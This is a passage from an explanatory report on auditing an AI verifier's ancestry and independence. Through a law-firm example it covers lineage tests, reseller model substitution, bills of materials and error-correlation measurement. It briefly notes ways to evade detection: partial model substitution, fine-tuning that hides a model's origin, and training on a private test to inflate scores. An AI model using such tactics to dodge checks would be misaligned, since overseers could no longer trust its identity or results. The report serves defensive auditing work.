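Zhang and colleagues also mention two recent methods designed for auditing services, without giving error rates. One tests how stable a model's answers are near the limits of its knowledge. The other uses the ranks of a model's outputs. In a rank test, the buyer might run the genuine model 99 times on a prompt, add the service's answer, and sort all 100 by the probability that the genuine model assigns to them. If the service runs the same model with the same settings, its answer is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions. If its answers keep landing near the bottom over many prompts, the service is probably running a different model or different settings. This test also requires a trustworthy copy of the advertised model, which a buyer of Claude or GPT-6 Astra doesn't have.

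Partial substitution is harder to detect. Suppose a genuine model would match 39 of 40 Stemma answers and a substitute would match 10. If the service sends 30% of requests to the substitute, the expected score is about 30 of 40, which is much closer to the genuine model's score than to the substitute's.

### Positive and negative results

A positive result can establish descent only if the test rules out other explanations. The training-order test does this best, because a shared corpus, similar skills or similar wording can't make an independent model favour a random order. Near-identical weights throughout two models are also hard to explain in any other way. Tests based on similar outputs are less conclusive. Kuditipudi and colleagues applied Model Provenance Testing to two Pythia models that EleutherAI had trained separately on two versions of the Pile. The two models had a similarity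 of 0.80, higher than the 0.77 between one of them and a model fine-tuned from it. The test gave a p-value of about one in 100,000 for the hypothesis that the two models were independent, even though they were.

That false accusation would matter a great deal in a licensing dispute but much less to someone choosing a verifier, because the two Pythia models do share an ancestor, their training corpus. A buyer who finds that a reporter and a verifier are unusually similar has good reason to test how often they make the same errors, whether or not they share weights.

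A negative result doesn't prove independence, because real descendants sometimes pass as unrelated. Kuditipudi and colleagues found p-values of 0.64 and 0.33 for two models known to be fine-tuned from Pythia, and Stemma missed 12 of 98 related pairs. The two Pythia descendants had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so a vendor might have to damage its product to hide its origin this way.

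A negative result can still be evidence against a particular ancestor. Suppose the law firm thinks there is a 30% chance that Calloway fine-tuned Tern from a certain public model, and Stemma finds no match. Given Stemma's error rates, the chance falls to 0.30 × 0.122 / (0.30 × 0.122 + 0.70 × 0.99), or about 5%. But this estimate applies only to that model, and only to descent through weights.

Qiu and colleagues also propose using their p-value as a "non-infringement score", with a high value as evidence that a model isn't derived from any of the candidates. The average score was above 0.85 when none of the candidates was an ancestor and near zero when at least one was. However, every model in the first group did have a known parent, which the team had left out of the candidate pool. The score may be good evidence about the listed candidates, but it doesn't rule out descent from a model the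 tester left out.

Even a complete list of base models wouldn't show how Heron and Tern are related, because their connection comes from text that Marl generated. None of these tests reliably detects this kind of link.

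## How to audit a verifier's provenance

Vendor documents can be wrong or incomplete, forensic tests rarely detect a shared teacher, and a measured error correlation doesn't show what caused it. A buyer can offset some of these weaknesses by combining all three kinds of evidence and recording what remains unknown. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) sets out a seven-step protocol for auditing AI agents, and one step compares the ancestry of the auditing system with that of the system it audits. The law firm that uses Heron to summarise contracts could adapt the protocol into six steps for choosing a verifier.

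### Step 1: Record the reporter's ancestors

The firm starts with Heron, the model it already uses, and records its exact version, base model, teachers, synthetic datasets and web corpora. It then does the same for each ancestor it finds. The firm traces Heron to Basalt and then to Marl, where it has to stop because the developer doesn't publish Marl's sources.

Each entry needs a source, a date and a status, such as "vendor's statement", "confirmed by test" or "unknown". If the firm leaves an entry blank, a later reader can't tell whether the vendor had no teachers to declare or nobody asked.

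Ghanem and Al-Bander also count software tools, safety filters and hosting as parts that two systems can share, and they record the configuration actually in use. For the law firm, the most important of these is any program that turns scanned contracts into text for both models.

### Step 2: Confirm which model the verifier's service runs

A verifier's documented ancestry is useful only if the documented model is the one answering the firm's requests. The risk that another model is answering is greatest with resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied services that resell access to commercial models without documenting where they send the requests. They found 17 such services in use across 187 academic papers and tested eight models on each of three popular services. In 11 of the 24 cases, a fingerprinting program called LLMmap matched the answers to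 a different model from the one advertised. On two services, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

Accuracy tests can miss a substitution. One service appeared to be selling Qwen2.5-7B as GPT-4o mini. The genuine models scored 42.9% and 44.6% on difficult science questions, although Qwen did much worse on competition mathematics. Fingerprints can also match when a service performs badly. All three services' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash had fingerprints that matched the right model, but they answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service.

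To measure LLMmap's error rates, the team set up six services, three of which secretly ran a different model. LLMmap missed the substitutions in 5% of trials and wrongly flagged the other three services in 3%. Suppose that one service in ten substitutes another model. Then a service that fails the test has a 78% chance of running a substitute, and one that passes has a chance of less than 1%. A failure is therefore a reason to repeat the test and question the vendor, but not proof of fraud. A pass applies only to the period of the test, since the service could switch models the next day.

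An honest service can also fail a provenance test because of hidden instructions that the provider adds to every request. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that these instructions can change a model's text enough for a test to wrongly indicate that the provider has swapped the model. The paper's test gives the service and the genuine model the same tasks and compares how often each calls particular software tools, which depends less on the added instructions. This test would suit a verifier that searches a legal database, but not one that only reads and comments without using tools.

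None of these tests will work if Calloway sells Tern only through its own website, because the firm has nothing to compare it with. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes that a trusted auditor hold secret material for checking a model's identity from the reasoning summaries that users see. Until vendors offer something similar, the firm can ask Calloway to commit in its contract to naming the model version, announcing changes and never forwarding requests to another company's model. The firm should also run its own checks through the software its lawyers use, because a service may treat requests differently depending on the program that sends them.

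### Step 3: Get the verifier's ancestry in writing

The firm sends the vendor specific questions and decides in advance which answers it will accept.

| Question | Useful answer | Answer to record as "unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| Which base model did you start from? | The exact name and version, or a statement that training began from random weights | "Our proprietary model" |
| Which models were teachers? | Every model whose answers, rankings or probabilities the vendor used, and for which subjects | "Industry-standard training methods" |
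| Which synthetic datasets did you use? | The name and version of each one, however small, and the model that wrote it | "Licensed and public datasets" |
| Which web corpora did you use? | The name of each corpus, or the monthly crawls and the filtering rules | "Publicly available web data" |

The words "however small" are necessary because the EU's disclosure rules let providers leave out the names of small public datasets.

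Some claims need more evidence than a vendor's statement. If a vendor charges more because it pretrained its model from scratch, the firm can ask for training logs and early checkpoints like those Upstage showed in Seoul. These can't rule out a teacher model, so the firm would also need lists of the training files and bills from any outside AI services. Vendors may not want to show these to a customer, but might let an outside auditor inspect them under a confidentiality agreement. The vendor's deadline to answer should fall before the firm starts testing, so that the vendor can't fit its answers to the results.

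A vendor may not know the answer. Calloway can name Lantern, the dataset of commercial law questions, without knowing which model wrote the answers. The firm should then ask for Lantern's version and download date, and ask the university group that published it which model it used. If the group doesn't reply, the firm records the generating model as unknown.

If a vendor refuses to answer, Ghanem and Al-Bander's rule is that unknown ancestry never counts as independent. The firm can still consider the verifier and measure how many of the reporter's errors it catches, but it should use a larger test and give the vendor's claims of independence no weight. It can also ask for a contractual promise that the verifier doesn't descend from particular models, such as Basalt and Marl. A vendor that won't disclose its full list may still agree to this.

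### Bills of materials and signed weights

Some vendors will answer with a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a product. Several organisations have extended the idea to AI. In May the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of 50 minimum elements for an AI version. They include each model's name, version, producer, training methods and licence, and each dataset's source and processing. Whoever compiles the record writes "unknown" for a missing version number or file hash. Another element covers the outside services that a product connects to, so a complete record would show whether a vendor forwards requests to another company's model.

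The G7 list has no separate element for a base model or a teacher. It mentions both only as examples of what the free-text model description could contain. For synthetic data, it suggests recording the method of creation, which a vendor could do without naming the model that wrote the text. It also has no element for the share of training data from each source, so a reader couldn't tell a slight influence from a dominant one.

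SPDX 3.0, an open standard for bills of materials, has separate sections for models and datasets. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes entries for a model's data sources, training configuration and known risks. A vendor could name a teacher model under data sources, but a buyer would have to ask for this information.

Most records contain little about ancestry. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an automatic tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models. Only 39% named a dataset, and none had anything in the field for training information. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions were substantive. The tool takes its information from public model pages, so it may have caused some of the gaps itself. Its completeness score doesn't check for a base model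 or teacher, so a record could get a perfect score without naming either.

If a vendor supplies a model's weights, a signature lets the firm confirm that the file it uses every day is the one it tested, but the signature contains no information about how the developer trained the model. The developer runs the file through a program that calculates a hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single weight, and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone who has the file can check the signature with the matching public key. A customer of a hosted service never receives the file, so it can't make this check.

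Other systems sign the training history too. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, which produces a signed bill of materials during training, and AICert, which uses secure hardware to link a model's outputs to its training configuration and the hashes of its datasets. These make it harder to rewrite the history later, but a signed record can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that recorded hashes of web pages. In 74 cases, the recording program had stopped at exactly its size limit, so the hash was correct but probably covered only the first part of the page. A vendor could also sign an accurate list of 20 datasets and omit the twenty-first. The firm should therefore have the vendor state what the record covers and what it omits.

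### Step 4: Test the claims

The firm already has a list of Heron's ancestors, so it can test for those instead of checking the verifier against every known model. This also reduces the chance of a false match. If Basalt's weights are public, the firm can build a Stemma question set from Basalt's distinctive wrong answers and put the questions to each candidate verifier. If a vendor supplies the verifier's weights, the firm can compare them directly with Basalt's. The firm has no reliable test for descent from Marl through text, so it will usually have to rely on the vendor's word for that entry.

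If a test contradicts the vendor's statement, the firm should ask for an explanation and treat the two models as related until it gets a convincing one. It shouldn't accuse the vendor on the test result alone, as Wu and colleagues warn.

### Step 5: Measure joint failure

The most useful measurement is how many of the reporter's real errors each verifier misses. In an invented example, the law firm has Heron summarise 1,000 old contracts, and its lawyers find that 100 of the summaries are wrong. They finish marking before they see any verifier's verdict, so the verdicts can't influence them. Two verifiers then check all 1,000 summaries. Verifier A's vendor made it by fine-tuning Basalt, Heron's base model. Verifier B has no known relation to Heron. A verifier makes an error when it passes a wrong summary or rejects a right one.

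| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on all 1,000 summaries | 100 | 150 |
| Heron's errors missed | 45 | 22 |
| Heron's errors caught (95% confidence interval) | 55 (45 to 64) | 78 (69 to 85) |
| Right summaries rejected | 55 | 128 |
| Error correlation with Heron (95% confidence interval) | 0.39 (0.30 to 0.48) | 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.14) |

When the two error rates differ, the correlation is:

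r = (share both get wrong − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1−p₁) × p₂(1−p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates. For Verifier B, this gives (0.022 − 0.10 × 0.15) / √(0.09 × 0.1275), or about 0.07.

B catches 23 more of Heron's errors than A does. A buyer who compared only accuracy would still choose A, because it is right on 90% of the summaries and B on 85%. If both verifiers missed 12 of the same errors, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between their catch rates is 11 to 35 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain B's advantage. Using both verifiers would leave only those 12 errors undetected.

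B catches more errors than A but requires more checking. It flags 206 summaries (78 wrong and 128 right), while A flags 110. If a lawyer needs ten minutes to check each one, B's flags take about 34 hours and A's about 18. The lawyer finds 23 more errors in the extra 16 hours, or one about every 42 minutes. That is probably worthwhile for notice periods in large contracts, but may not be for internal notes.

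The precision of the catch rates depends on the number of errors, not the number of summaries. If Heron had made only 20 errors, and A had caught 11 and B had caught 16, the intervals would be about 34% to 74% and 58% to 92%. They overlap so much that the firm couldn't be confident that B was better.

Leniency can also produce a high correlation. A verifier that passed every summary would make the same 100 errors as Heron, giving a correlation of 1 even if the two were unrelated. The firm can check for this by giving both verifiers 100 wrong summaries from another source, such as trainee lawyers or an unrelated model. If A misses 45 of Heron's errors but only 15 of the others, it is worse at catching Heron's mistakes in particular. If it misses 45 of each, it is too lenient in general. The two sets should contain similar kinds of mistake, or the comparison may reflect how hard the mistakes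 are to catch.

Adding more relatives of A would help very little. Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a model from safety engineering in which some errors have a common cause that affects every related system, while the rest are independent. With A's figures, about 41 of the 45 joint errors have a common cause. A second, equally accurate verifier built on Basalt would reduce missed errors from 45 to about 42, and adding more relatives could not reduce them below about 41. One correlation can't establish this limit exactly, and Ghanem and Al-Bander treat such figures as the highest value consistent with the data.

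### Step 6: Decide, record the unknowns and repeat

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade the independence of two AI systems from 0 to 3.

| Grade | What the two systems share |
|---|---|
| 0 | The same model family and version, instructions, safety filters, tools and hosting |
| 1 | Tools, safety filters or hosting, but with different model versions |
| 2 | At most a cloud provider, with different model families, vendors and tools |
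| 3 | No component that learned from data, with separate access to the evidence and verifiable ancestry |

If a vendor withholds its model's ancestry, the grade can't exceed 1. The scale can quickly rule out poor choices, but it can't replace the error measurement. Verifier A would get 0 or 1, depending on how the firm counts a fine-tuned version. Verifier B could also get no more than 1 if its ancestry is only partly documented, even though it catches far more errors. The grades also depend mainly on model families and vendors, so two models with a common teacher could receive a 2. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate detection rates for different combinations of grades, but they use assumed values rather than measurements.

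In the example, the firm would probably choose B for contracts where a missed error is expensive. For notice periods, the firm could add a simple program that looks up each statute in a table. The program has no training data, so it can't have learned Marl's mistake, but it and Heron could still both fail if they read the same badly scanned page.

A named person should sign the decision and keep a record of the model versions, the vendors' answers, the unknowns, the test results and the date. The firm should also keep the summaries and verdicts, because it may not be able to reproduce them. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) notes that requests to Anthropic's retired models fail on the company's own platforms. It also doesn't count a check as independent if the same organisation controls both sides, so a test that Calloway ran on Tern wouldn't replace the firm's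 own.

The firm should repeat the error measurement whenever either vendor updates its model, since a new version may have a new base model or teacher. It can limit its questions to what has changed and run the service check again. Vendors don't always announce updates, so a smaller test every few months is also sensible. The firm should add new contracts each time and keep the answers private. Otherwise a vendor could train on the test, and its verifier would look more accurate than it is.

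### Why an audit can't certify independence

Suppose Verifier B is Tern. Even if the measured correlation of 0.07 is accurate, Tern might still pass Heron's 30-day mistake, since it's possible that none of the 1,000 contracts involved that notice period. A larger test would reduce this risk but couldn't remove it. Even if Tern had caught all 100 of Heron's errors, the data would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 3%.

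The documents and forensic tests can also miss an ancestor, and even a complete list of ancestors wouldn't rule out shared errors. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) used auditing models that differed from the models they checked, but acknowledges that separately developed models can still share biases. Ghanem and Al-Bander say they assume, rather than establish, that systems with no shared components have zero correlation.

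An audit can support a statement such as "Verifier B caught 78% of Heron's errors on these contracts (95% confidence interval 69% to 85%), and we don't know who wrote one of its training datasets", but it can't certify that the two models are independent.
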